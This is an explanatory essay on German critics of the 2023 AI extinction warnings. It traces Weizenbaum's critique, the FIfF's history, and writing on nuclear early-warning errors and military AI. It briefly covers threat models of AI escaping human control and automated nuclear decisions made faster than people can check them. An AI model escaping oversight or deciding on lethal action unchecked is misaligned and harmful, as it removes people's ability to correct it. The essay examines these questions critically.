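# The German critical computing argument that AI extinction warnings are hype and a distraction

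## What did the 2023 extinction warnings say, and what was the first reply?

An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. Philosophers and computer scientists had issued such warnings for years, mostly to small audiences. Two made headlines around the world in the spring of 2023, a few months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. An open letter in March called for a halt to the largest training projects, and a one-sentence statement followed in May. Critics answered within days. In Germany, much of the criticism came from computer scientists and social researchers who treat computing as a matter of power, interests and responsibility. They hold that the warnings exaggerate what the technology is, draw attention away from the harm it already does and suit large American technology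 companies.

Most of these warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical or emerging system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions differ, however. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the March letter, uses the term for systems that compete with the best humans at almost any task, while some critics reserve it for systems with consciousness and emotion. People can therefore agree about what present systems do and still disagree about whether AGI is near. The other recurring term in the dispute is "present harms", which means damage that AI already does or supports, such as surveillance, discrimination, exploited data work, fraud, military use and energy consumption.

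### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March and circulated widely by the end of that month. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. AI research in general could continue. The signatories also asked lawmakers for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks that identify synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

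The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter. The signatories came closest when they asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". A permanent loss of control falls under the definition above, so the letter counts as an extinction warning, though a hedged one. In the same passage, the signatories also asked about propaganda in information channels and the automation of jobs, neither of which requires a machine more capable than those of 2023.

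The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several other organisations. The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it, as did the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The count passed 1,000 in the first days and later reached 31,810. The early counts may be unreliable, because someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release and people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute says that it then improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list are genuine.

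The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May. In a single sentence of 22 words, its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as "pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at release in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and the chief executives of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the former United Nations disarmament chief Angela Kane and several professors at Chinese universities also signed. No leaders of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press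 Release* (2023). Musk had not signed either, and many of the signatories came from Europe, according to The Next Web's *AI poses 'risk of extinction,' warn European tech luminaries* (2023).

The pause proposed in the March letter would have stopped the central work of a handful of companies for half a year. The May sentence names a risk and ranks it, but proposes no measure, sets no deadline and is addressed to no one in particular. The centre presented it as a way to "open up discussion" and to show how many experts took the danger seriously. An executive could sign it without changing anything in his laboratory. People who suspect that extinction warnings suit the companies can therefore criticise the May sentence more easily than the March letter. However, the Future of Life Institute did say it believed that laboratory leaders would themselves like a pause and that competition kept them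 from it.

Neither organisation denied that AI was already doing damage. The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it was crucial to address effects that people around the world already felt, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks. The 22-word statement that the newspapers printed included none of this.

The warnings continued in 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humans, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed again, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

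### The first replies

The best-known early reply to the pause letter came from researchers whom the letter cites in its support. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as Shmargaret Shmitchell) published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together by probability, without understanding them. The Future of Life Institute cited the paper in the letter's first footnote, alongside Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The four researchers had instead warned about the damage large models do in use and people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text.

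They answered on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, and with the principle that unelected technology leaders should not decide these matters alone, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (DAIR, 2023). They traced the focus on hypothetical powerful minds to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now, which they called a dangerous ideology. They pointed instead to the exploitation of workers and the taking of data to build products that enrich a few firms, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

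Their argument about agency is the most relevant to the later German debate. They wrote that talk of "digital minds" leads people to trust the output of systems like ChatGPT and to credit a machine with actions for which a company is responsible. In their words, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They therefore demanded that companies disclose their training data and model designs and answer for what their products put out. They also called for the people most affected to have a say, including workers traumatised by filtering such output and artists whose work companies have taken. They described the race for larger models as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change.

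The authors overstated one point when they wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The signatories had asked about propaganda and jobs, and had demanded the watermarks that the authors themselves endorsed. But the charge is fair about the workers who label and filter data, and the artists and writers whose material went into the models without their consent, because the letter doesn't mention them.

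Mitchell went further in an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said that the letter set priorities and told a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, and that being able to ignore active harms was a privilege. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The German broadcaster DW, in a report based on news agency material, quoted Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who said such statements "are meant to raise hype" and called for more transparency instead of a pause. By the time of the May statement, the suspicion was common enough that the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy in the second half of its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023).

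The Future of Life Institute answered the charge of hype on the day DAIR published its reply. It conceded that it might be wrong about AGI, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. For readers who thought AGI was hype, it gave examples of harm that did not depend on AGI. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could propose biochemical weapons, and a newspaper had reported a suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The institute also listed present harms, from discrimination to environmental damage, and said that work on them and work on future dangers were not mutually exclusive. This answers a charge of indifference, but it does not show whether the two kinds of work compete for the same attention and money.

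In Germany an early academic reply came from Urs Gasser, who holds a chair in the governance of technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and previously directed an internet research centre at Harvard. In a TUM interview of 3 April 2023, *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help*, he said that the letter took attention from questions that deserved it more. He argued that talk of AGI distracted from a careful discussion of the risks and opportunities of products then entering the market, and that the focus on successors to GPT-4 drew attention away from the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already spreading. He also said that the spectacular demand for a pause obscured existing instruments, such as the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, and more than 400 tools for applying them, or a 70-page American guideline on detecting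 bias.

Gasser also thought a pause would fail because nobody could enforce it worldwide and six months was too short to put the proposed regulation in place. He preferred to ban uses that society does not want, such as autonomous weapons, and to manage risk over a system's whole life, with stricter duties where more is at stake. He credited the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers were still negotiating, with taking this approach. The letter's signatories also asked for much of this, including audits, liability and new authorities. Gasser disagreed with them mainly about the pause and AGI. He conceded much of their point about safety, saying that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems so that they would always be reliable and harmless.

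German privacy advocates did not all react the same way. BvD's *6-monatige Pause für KI-Entwicklung* (2023), a press release of 5 April from the professional association of German data protection officers, announced that the association's chairman, Thomas Spaeing, had signed the pause letter. His stated reason closely translates a passage in the letter about a race out of control among laboratories whose systems not even their creators understand. But he explained the missing "management" in terms of his own profession, as auditability and risk management. The association expected standardised test procedures to result, with which data protection officers could help companies use AI lawfully, so that patients, customers and job applicants could trust the handling of their data. Spaeing's reasons for signing therefore had a lot to do with present harms, although the letter was about runaway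 machines.

In the same month, other data protection specialists wrote directly to OpenAI. In *Offener Brief an das US-Unternehmen Open AI als Entwickler des Textroboters ChatGPT*, Brink, Schwartmann and Voss (2023) said that careless use of such software was becoming a problem and that the technology conflicted with many interests that European law protects. They also asked how transparent its algorithms were. Stefan Brink had been the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, Rolf Schwartmann is a law professor in Cologne, and Axel Voss is a member of the European Parliament.

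### Critical informatics and the four claims

None of these early German voices spoke for critical informatics, the tradition that later adopted the criticism. This German-speaking tradition in computer science studies computing as a matter of power, interests and responsibility. Three organisations matter for what follows. About 200 computer scientists founded the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF, after its German name) in Bonn in 1984. One co-founder was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer pioneer who became a critic of his field. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, a research institute for digitalisation founded in 2017 with federal and state money, bears his name. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) has represented computer scientists since 1969 and, with more than 17,000 individual members, is the largest professional society of its kind in the German-speaking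 world, according to its *About us* page. Quotations in this debate often fail to distinguish between a member's essay, an article in an organisation's journal and a resolution by the organisation, which carry different weight.

The criticism that writers from this milieu have developed since 2023, Rainer Rehak of the FIfF and the Weizenbaum Institute prominent among them, contains four claims:

- The distraction claim: extinction warnings take attention and political effort away from present harms.
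- The hype claim: extinction warnings exaggerate what AI products can do and so advertise them.
- The interest claim: extinction warnings serve the commercial or political interests of large, mostly American, technology companies.
- The tool claim: AI systems have no intentions of their own and only carry out purposes set by organisations.

DAIR's reply of March 2023 already contains an early form of each claim, although DAIR gave profit as the motive for building the models and said less about who gains from the warnings. The tool claim is older. FIfF's *[DIGITALISIERUNG] — [FRIEDEN] — [VERANTWORTUNG]* (2021), a brochure about the association's work, called AI a technical tool, not an actor, and dismissed ideas of an artificial superintelligence as crazy. Gasser made only the distraction claim, and Björklund's remark was only the hype claim.

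People who accept one of the four claims often accept the others, but each needs its own evidence. Testing the distraction claim requires looking at newspaper coverage, budgets and laws to see whether present harms received less attention, money and legislation after the warnings than they would have without them. The hype claim depends on what AI products can do, which has changed a great deal since GPT-4, so a verdict that was reasonable in 2023 may not be reasonable now. The interest claim depends on what companies have lobbied for and what they have gained. The tool claim is partly philosophical, because "intention" has several meanings, and partly about what systems do without being told to.

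A reader could accept the distraction and interest claims in full and still think the May 2023 statement was correct, because those claims concern the effects of the warnings and who benefits from them. A well-founded warning can crowd out other concerns as easily as a foolish one, and a maker of smoke alarms can profit from accurate talk about fire. The tool claim could also be true without making anyone safe, since an autopilot has no intentions and a faulty one can still bring down an aircraft.

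## What did Joseph Weizenbaum object to in artificial intelligence?

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) wrote one of the first computer programs that could hold something like a conversation, and people's reactions to it made him a critic of his own field. He came from a Jewish family that fled Nazi Germany for the United States in 1936. According to Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he designed a computer system for the Bank of America in 1955 and taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1963 until he retired in 1988. German readers know him mainly through *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Suhrkamp published in German in 1978 under a title meaning "the power of computers and the powerlessness of reason". That edition had reached its 15th printing by 2020, according to Sarasin (2022).

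### ELIZA and its users

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program that ran on a large shared computer at MIT. The user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter, and the program typed a reply. It had no store of facts about the world. It looked up each word of the sentence in a list of keywords (the longest list at the time held about 50) and picked the highest-ranked match. It then tried that keyword's patterns until one fitted. The pattern cut the sentence into pieces, and a second rule put some of them into a ready-made reply.

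Weizenbaum's worked example for his program ELIZA is the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The keyword is "you", and one of its patterns matches any sentence that contains "you" and, somewhere later, "me". The pattern splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reply rule discards the first piece and inserts the third into a fixed frame, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same with "envy" or "bore", because the rule doesn't depend on the verb's meaning. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who catches only a couple of words and wants to seem interested.

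He also printed a longer conversation with a young woman. When she typed "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program dropped the word before the comma, swapped "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", and typed "Your boyfriend made you come here". Near the end she typed only "Bullies", and the program asked whether that had anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend had made her come there. The program had stored a reworded copy of the earlier sentence because "my" was the sentence's main keyword, and it printed the copy when an input contained no keyword, which made it look like a therapist making a connection. At other times it answered such inputs with stock phrases such as "Please go on".

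ELIZA's rules were in a separate script that anyone could replace, and scripts in German and Welsh already existed. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encouraged patients to talk and often repeated their own words to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing without losing the patient's trust. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a study of the program's history, warns against reading the whole project through Weizenbaum's later remarks about this illusion of understanding. The full title of his 1966 article describes a program "for the study of natural language communication", a broader aim than parodying a therapist.

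Weizenbaum wrote the article to make ELIZA seem less magical. Such programs could "dazzle even the most experienced observer", he said, but once one was explained in plain language "its magic crumbles away". Yet he reported that some users had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw a wider problem, because people were beginning to base important decisions on computer output and, like ELIZA's users, had to judge how far to believe it, and he concluded that "a certain danger lurks there".

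Three reactions to his program ELIZA shocked Joseph Weizenbaum, according to *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* (Floyd, 2023), an essay by a German-speaking computer scientist who had been his friend since the early 1970s. Practising psychotherapists thought an improved version could automate their work. Users confided in the program as if it were a person. Many people also believed it could be the basis for a general solution to getting computers to understand language, although Weizenbaum had just shown that it understood nothing.

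In his book, Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces the passage. Weizenbaum took her request as a sign of how quickly normal people could fall into delusion. The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because he published it ten years later and a person may want privacy while typing about her life even if she knows that nobody is listening.

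The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles human speech is now called the ELIZA effect. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* says that probably no one took ELIZA for an intelligent being, yet many users felt that it understood them. If that is right, the effect does not require a false belief that the program is intelligent, and explaining the program, which was Weizenbaum's remedy in 1966, may not dispel it.

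The therapists angered him more than the users did. He thought it disrespectful to hand people who needed help over to a computer. He also asked what these therapists must think of their own work if they believed that a program with a few dozen keywords had begun to do it. In his view, they could believe this only if they already saw themselves as processing information according to rules. He feared that when people credit machines with human qualities, they also come to think of human beings as machines.

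### From judgment to calculation

In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*, Joseph Weizenbaum objected to the idea that every judgment is a calculation nobody has yet written down. He did expect computers to go very far in calculation. A calculation applies rules to given quantities, so anyone who follows the rules gets the same result. A person who judges also has to decide what should count and how much, and is responsible for the choice. For example, a program can add up a defendant's previous convictions, but somebody has to decide whether a hard childhood should soften the sentence.

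Weizenbaum's main objection would hold even if machines did everything their makers promised. "Computers can make judicial decisions, computers can make psychiatric judgments", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation*, but "they ought not be given such tasks". They might even reach "correct" decisions, he added, though on grounds that no human being should accept. A critic who says that AI products cannot do what their makers promise, by contrast, has to check this claim again with every new product.

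One part of Weizenbaum's case depended on the state of the technology. He wrote that because people do not now have any way of making computers wise, they ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" leaves open the possibility that this could change, which much of the book seems to rule out.

The moral argument faces a serious objection. If a program decided asylum cases more accurately and with less prejudice than overworked officials do, refusing to use it would leave some refugees without protection, and it is not obvious that the dignity of a human decision outweighs this. Someone who shares Weizenbaum's view can reply that a refugee is owed a decision by a person who knows what fear and loss are, and who can be held accountable for it. The two sides disagree about whether the value of a judgment lies entirely in its result, and I don't see how a test of accuracy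 could settle that.

Weizenbaum called the wider habit the "imperialism of instrumental reason". People reason instrumentally when they look for the best means to an end without examining the end itself. A University of St Andrews lecture slide on his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* includes his example from the Vietnam War. A group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but thought moral opposition was not enough. They offered the military a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines, and so replaced the question of whether to kill people with the question of how.

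He did not blame computers for this habit. In a passage that David Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that their introduction had "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures that already existed. Fuchs-Kittowski, in *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, describes him as a critic of society who did not see himself as a critic of computers or AI. According to an essay in The Guardian (2023), he saw the computer revolution as closer to a counter-revolution, because the machines strengthened institutions that might otherwise have had to change.

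Weizenbaum also thought that scientists should refuse some research, and he named two kinds of computer application to avoid. The first was any that he thought should disgust a civilised person, such as a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. The second was any that would meet no pressing need and would have irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, finds Weizenbaum eloquent on the need for moral limits to science but thinks his criteria are weaker. Disgust is a poor guide here, since surgeons now connect brains to computers to help paralysed patients.

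Weizenbaum wanted to avoid speech recognition, among other applications. He thought it might cost too much for even a large hospital, and he feared that the Navy would use it to control ships by voice and that others would use it to monitor telephone calls. In the University of St Andrews' *And finally …*, a lecturer answers, "Sorry Joe, AI is out there". Weizenbaum was wrong about the cost, and he missed how much the technology would help people who cannot type. But cheap transcription does make the monitoring he feared easier, because it allows far more telephone calls to be searched than people could listen to.

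A member of MIT's AI laboratory, signing as BEN (1976), wrote in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* that the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers.

### Programs that nobody understands

The book's fourth chapter, *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, is about programmers who cannot stop programming. In it, Weizenbaum (1976) calls the programmer "a creator of universes for which he alone is the lawgiver". He wrote that no playwright or emperor ever had such obedient troops, because the systems "compliantly obey their laws". People who argue that AI is a tool can cite these lines in support.

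In the ninth chapter, "Incomprehensible Programs", he described what happens to this power when programs grow. Teams write large systems over many years, and by the time an organisation starts to use one, most of the original programmers have left and others have patched it. The machine still follows its rules exactly, but no single person or small team knows what all the rules are. Weizenbaum concluded that organisations then make decisions by criteria that nobody can state, and that nobody dares to change the criteria because nobody can predict what else would change.

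Weizenbaum also objected to blaming computers for human decisions. He told how the American military hid its bombing of Cambodia by entering false targets into its own computers, and how senior officials believed the resulting reports. When the deception came out, Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, regretted that the military had become slaves to its computers. Weizenbaum objected that people had ordered the bombing and falsified the records. He said much the same about the belief that technical progress is inevitable, which he thought eased the conscience of everyone who held it.

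Engineers could meet part of this objection by building programs that display their reasoning and let users question and overrule them. Such programs would be less dangerous by Weizenbaum's own standard, but they would not answer his moral argument, because he would have opposed letting even a perfectly transparent program act as a judge.

### War, catastrophe and the successors of humanity

Weizenbaum knew military research firsthand. The Pentagon's research agency helped fund ELIZA, as a note in the 1966 article acknowledges. Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) recalls that Weizenbaum was committed to general disarmament and helped found two associations of critical computer professionals, one in the United States with the AI researcher Terry Winograd and the FIfF in Germany with Floyd. In his 1986 essay *Not Without Us*, Weizenbaum told computer professionals that nobody could build the weapons then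 threatening mass murder without their willing help. He added that the cost of these weapons condemned countless people, especially children, to poverty. He cited both a possible catastrophe and a present harm in demanding that his colleagues stop helping to build such weapons.

Weizenbaum used equally drastic language in a newspaper article of January 2008, two months before he died. He wrote that science and technology would not save the planet from climate change, and that coming generations would face a hell on earth unless people resisted the greed of global capitalism. He did not object to talk of catastrophe as such, but in the catastrophes he described, people caused the damage through war and greed.

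Weizenbaum most sharply criticized colleagues who looked forward to machines that would surpass human beings. Some AI researchers described the brain as a "meat machine", and the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's children and heirs in *Mind Children* (1988). According to the Weizenbaum Institute, Weizenbaum saw contempt for human life behind such hopes. He thought these men wanted to prove God a bad engineer by building better humans, and he suspected that they envied women's ability to bear children.

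He also compared the machine metaphor with the Nazis' portrayal of Jews as vermin, which had made mass murder seem legitimate. He said of comparing people to machines, "These metaphors destroy the reverence for man; they make his possible end seem bearable." The argument has a gap, since many people believe the brain is a physical mechanism and still value human life. It works better against those who say that a more intelligent successor would make humanity's disappearance acceptable. According to *Human-like Computers*, he never distanced himself from his early position and grew more convinced over the decades that people's attitude to computers was going badly wrong.

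### Floyd's encounter with ChatGPT

The centenary of Weizenbaum's birth fell in January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Christiane Floyd gave the opening talk of the Weizenbaum Institute's jubilee year that month and experimented with the chatbot from April to August. She started with his advice to look at a program's inner workings until the magic crumbles, and found that this no longer worked. Specialists could explain ELIZA, which gave stable results for the same input. ChatGPT's general mechanics are also known, but not even its makers can predict its answer to a particular question. Floyd compared ELIZA to the Danube as a rivulet in the Black Forest, and ChatGPT to the mighty river it has become by the time it reaches Serbia.

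She asked ChatGPT about her own life, and it described her as a German computer scientist who had died in 2021. She was alive, and she is an Austrian from Vienna. The program apologised, but in a new conversation the next day it gave an exact date for her death. On different occasions it gave her birthplace as Ludwigshafen, Leipzig and Traunstein. When she asked about the First World War from the Habsburg empire's point of view, the answer left out the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

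Floyd concluded that the system replaces truth with the probability that certain words occur together. She called the result "ground knowledge", by analogy with ground meat, because nobody can tell where it came from. Her findings concern a 2023 chatbot, and she expected its successors to overcome some of its faults. Systems that search the web and link to their sources have since made it easier to check where a statement comes from. She also asked who is responsible for the output, which better software does not settle. If a patient talks to a chatbot before seeing a doctor, she asked, how can the doctor take responsibility for the diagnosis?

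Floyd complained that AI researchers prefer to discuss the "impact" of AI "as if the technology could act on its own", when they should discuss how people use it. She ended by saying that people are not at the mercy of AI and can make it serve human purposes. This is close to the tool claim, but two other passages in the essay complicate that claim. Floyd wrote that a program's unintended behaviour normally goes back to human error, but that ChatGPT regularly produces false statements without any such error, because of how it builds patterns. She also mentioned that its makers had urgently demanded regulation a few months after releasing it. Later critics often treat such demands as self-serving, but Floyd mentioned this one right after saying how hard the system is to understand and control.

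### What both sides can take from him

Weizenbaum taught later critics to distrust a machine that dazzles and to look for the people behind a decision that a computer seems to have made. He also held that computers tend to strengthen institutions that already have power. That view supports a general suspicion of large technology companies, but it does not by itself support the claim that extinction warnings serve their interests. He died fifteen years before the heads of AI laboratories signed an extinction warning, and he never had to explain why a company would warn the public about its own product.

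Weizenbaum gives less support to the claim that extinction warnings are a distraction. In *Not Without Us* he treated the threat of mass murder and the poverty of the living as two results of the same arms race, so a warning about one was also a warning about the other. A critic of extinction warnings can correctly reply that nuclear weapons existed in 1986, while superintelligence does not exist now. But that reply depends on a judgment about how likely the danger is, which citing Weizenbaum cannot justify.

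People who issue extinction warnings can cite Weizenbaum too. He wanted researchers to give up projects with irreversible and unforeseeable side effects, which is close to the reasoning behind the pause letter of March 2023. He took seriously the possibility that influential people in AI might not mind the end of humanity. He was prepared to grant computers a kind of intelligence, but thought it would always be alien to human concerns. But he did not describe machines that pursue their own goals against their makers, which is the danger many of the 2023 signatories had in mind. His attack on the myth of inevitability also applies to any laboratory that calls AI a mortal danger and builds it anyway because others would.

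In the chapter on incomprehensible programs, Weizenbaum quoted a 1960 article by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener warned that people might not understand what a fast machine was doing until long after it had finished, too late for their criticism to matter. Stuart Russell, whom the Future of Life Institute consulted about the pause letter, has quoted the same article to support his own warnings about AI.

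## What has the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace said about AI and catastrophe?

The FIfF was founded in 1984 out of fear of nuclear war. NATO had just begun to station new medium-range missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *#FIfFKon2023* (2024), the March 2024 issue of the association's quarterly journal, its chairman Stefan Hügel described the threat under which it was founded, recalling the siren tests of the 1980s, the fighter jets that practised low over German houses and the constant news of nuclear rearmament. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft* (2026), he wrote that the peace movement of those years had warned of a war that would probably have meant the end of humanity, and that perhaps only chance had prevented it.

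The association, whose members now criticise extinction warnings, therefore grew out of a movement that issued them, so its members can hardly object to predictions of mass death as such. Computer scientists were better placed than anyone else to give one version of the nuclear warning, because it was about software.

### How a computer error could start a nuclear war

Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann set out this argument in *Wissenschaft für den Frieden*, the December 2023 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation. Both have backgrounds in AI. Siekmann took up Germany's first professorship for computer science and AI in 1983 and helped found the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Bläsius, a retired professor from Trier, has studied the risk of accidental nuclear war since 1983, and the two published a technical article on it in 1987. Their 2023 text came out of a symposium for the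 fortieth anniversary of the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden* (Science and Peace), so it is not a FIfF position paper.

The argument starts from deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack if it can still strike back afterwards. If it fears that incoming missiles would destroy its own, it has a reason to launch its missiles before the others land. This policy, known as launch on warning, leaves only minutes to find out whether an attack is under way. Satellites look for missile launches, radar stations calculate flight paths, and listening devices in the oceans track submarines. Computers combine the data, and officers in command posts judge the result. An error at any of these points can look like an attack.

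Such errors have happened often. Bläsius and Siekmann cite a report to the US Senate by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, which counted 147 apparent threats between January 1979 and June 1980 that set off the lowest of three alarm levels, or about eight a month. Five cases reached the second level. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a rocket body in low orbit as a missile from a submarine. In November operators saw a massive missile strike because nobody had told them that a test program simulating attacks was running in the live warning system. In March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet exercise seemed to be heading for the United States. Twice that June a communications unit reported a mass attack because of a faulty chip. The unit constantly sent messages with zeros in the places reserved for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced the zeros with other digits.

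People caught all of these errors, but a good record over a few decades proves little about a danger that needs to happen only once. For example, if one false alarm a year reached the officers who advise on a counter-strike, and they recognised 99 out of every 100, the chance of at least one mistaken launch within forty years would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

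The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a satellite indicated five approaching American missiles. Checks showed that the satellite was working properly, and his instructions required him to pass the warning on. He thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles and treated the warning as a false alarm. Bläsius and Siekmann add that he hoped it was false and did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. They suspect that a machine might have judged the attack to be real from the same facts.

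Faster missiles and cruise missiles that can change course leave less time to respond to a nuclear alarm, and some people already call for AI systems that would assess an alarm and start the counter-strike without human involvement. Bläsius and Siekmann accept that people do not always judge better than machines. They discuss the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian crew shot down in January 2020, killing everyone on board, because it expected an American attack. A machine might have noticed that the radar signal was too large for a cruise missile, and it might have had time to check flight plans. Considering the political situation misled the Iranian crew, although it had helped Petrov reach the right judgement. Bläsius and Siekmann object to automation because the data in a nuclear alarm are too vague, uncertain and incomplete for either people or machines to judge reliably. If a machine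 decides within seconds, people have no time to check its decision and can only believe it.

Such an error usually does limited damage with conventional weapons, but with nuclear weapons, they write, the survival of all humanity may be at stake. This is an extinction warning in every respect except that the AI has no plan and does not need one. Governments create the danger by keeping missiles ready to launch, and AI would make it worse by taking over a judgment that nobody can check in time. They propose that governments reduce their nuclear weapons, lower alert levels, improve communication between nuclear powers, exchange more information about warning systems, and rule out automatic decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

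The argument has weak points. Its statistics are more than forty years old because governments rarely publish such failures. Bläsius and Siekmann expect the risk to rise sharply, but they infer this from a list of new weapons and political tensions and cannot measure it. Researchers also disagree about whether a nuclear war would kill everyone or leave survivors in a ruined world. None of this refutes the central point that people built a system in which a faulty chip could contribute to the deaths of millions.

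### Military AI and the limits of machines

In the December 2023 issue, Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye wrote about wars that people start on purpose. Kreowski is a retired professor of theoretical computer science in Bremen who sits on the FIfF's board, and Lye has been active in the association for about ten years. They trace military AI to the American Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983. The Pentagon planned to spend almost half a billion dollars over ten years on a speech assistant for pilots, a battle management system for the navy and self-driving vehicles for the army. It cut the programme short because it did not see quick successes. The goals remained, and the computing power to pursue them is now available.

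Kreowski and Lye point out that some weapons have long been able to act on their own. The American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have modes in which computers detect, target and attack incoming threats without human approval. They say full autonomy in drones is technically a software update, which manufacturers may have installed long ago without activating it. Whoever wrote the program would then have decided to kill some time before anyone knew who the victim would be. They also cite a German army paper that imagines swarms of up to 15,000 autonomous aircraft, and describe how American intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have moved their data to the clouds of Amazon and its competitors.

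Kreowski and Lye write that armies, governments and technology companies cause the harm, and that people remain in charge of the killing machines. They do not discuss AI itself causing human extinction. They come closest when they say that people already fear new biological and chemical weapons, and that nobody can yet estimate what programs like ChatGPT will bring for the military. Their claim that armed drones would not exist without AI is overstated, because people flew the early ones by remote control.

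Christian Heck, a researcher at the Academy of Media Arts Cologne and a member of both the FIfF and the GI, wrote about the first language models in military command software. His example is a product that the American data company Palantir released in April 2023. It is supposed to recognise enemy positions, propose countermeasures through a chat window and, where appropriate, carry them out itself, for instance by sending a reconnaissance drone. Heck insists that a person must make the final decision about life and death. But he concedes that in this kind of war nobody could decide anything without the machines, which produce most of what commanders see.

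Heck also says that such systems give human beings and "non-human artefacts" a new power to act politically. This fits poorly with the 2021 FIfF brochure, which called AI a technical tool and not an actor. The two are compatible if he means only that the software shapes what people can decide. Even so, a commander who sees the battlefield only through a program has less control over that program than the word "tool" suggests.

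Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski's article on Weizenbaum, contributed to a conference in November 2023, is one of the few texts in the issue that reject outright the idea that machines will displace humanity. Fuchs-Kittowski, a computer scientist who taught at East Berlin's Humboldt University, grants that ChatGPT shows enormous technical power. But he argues that computers only transform data, and that meaning arises when a conscious person interprets the result. By analogy, a biologist who knew every gene and protein of a chicken but had never heard of birds could not picture the animal from the data. He concludes that machines will neither disempower nor replace human beings, because they cannot think creatively or produce new knowledge.

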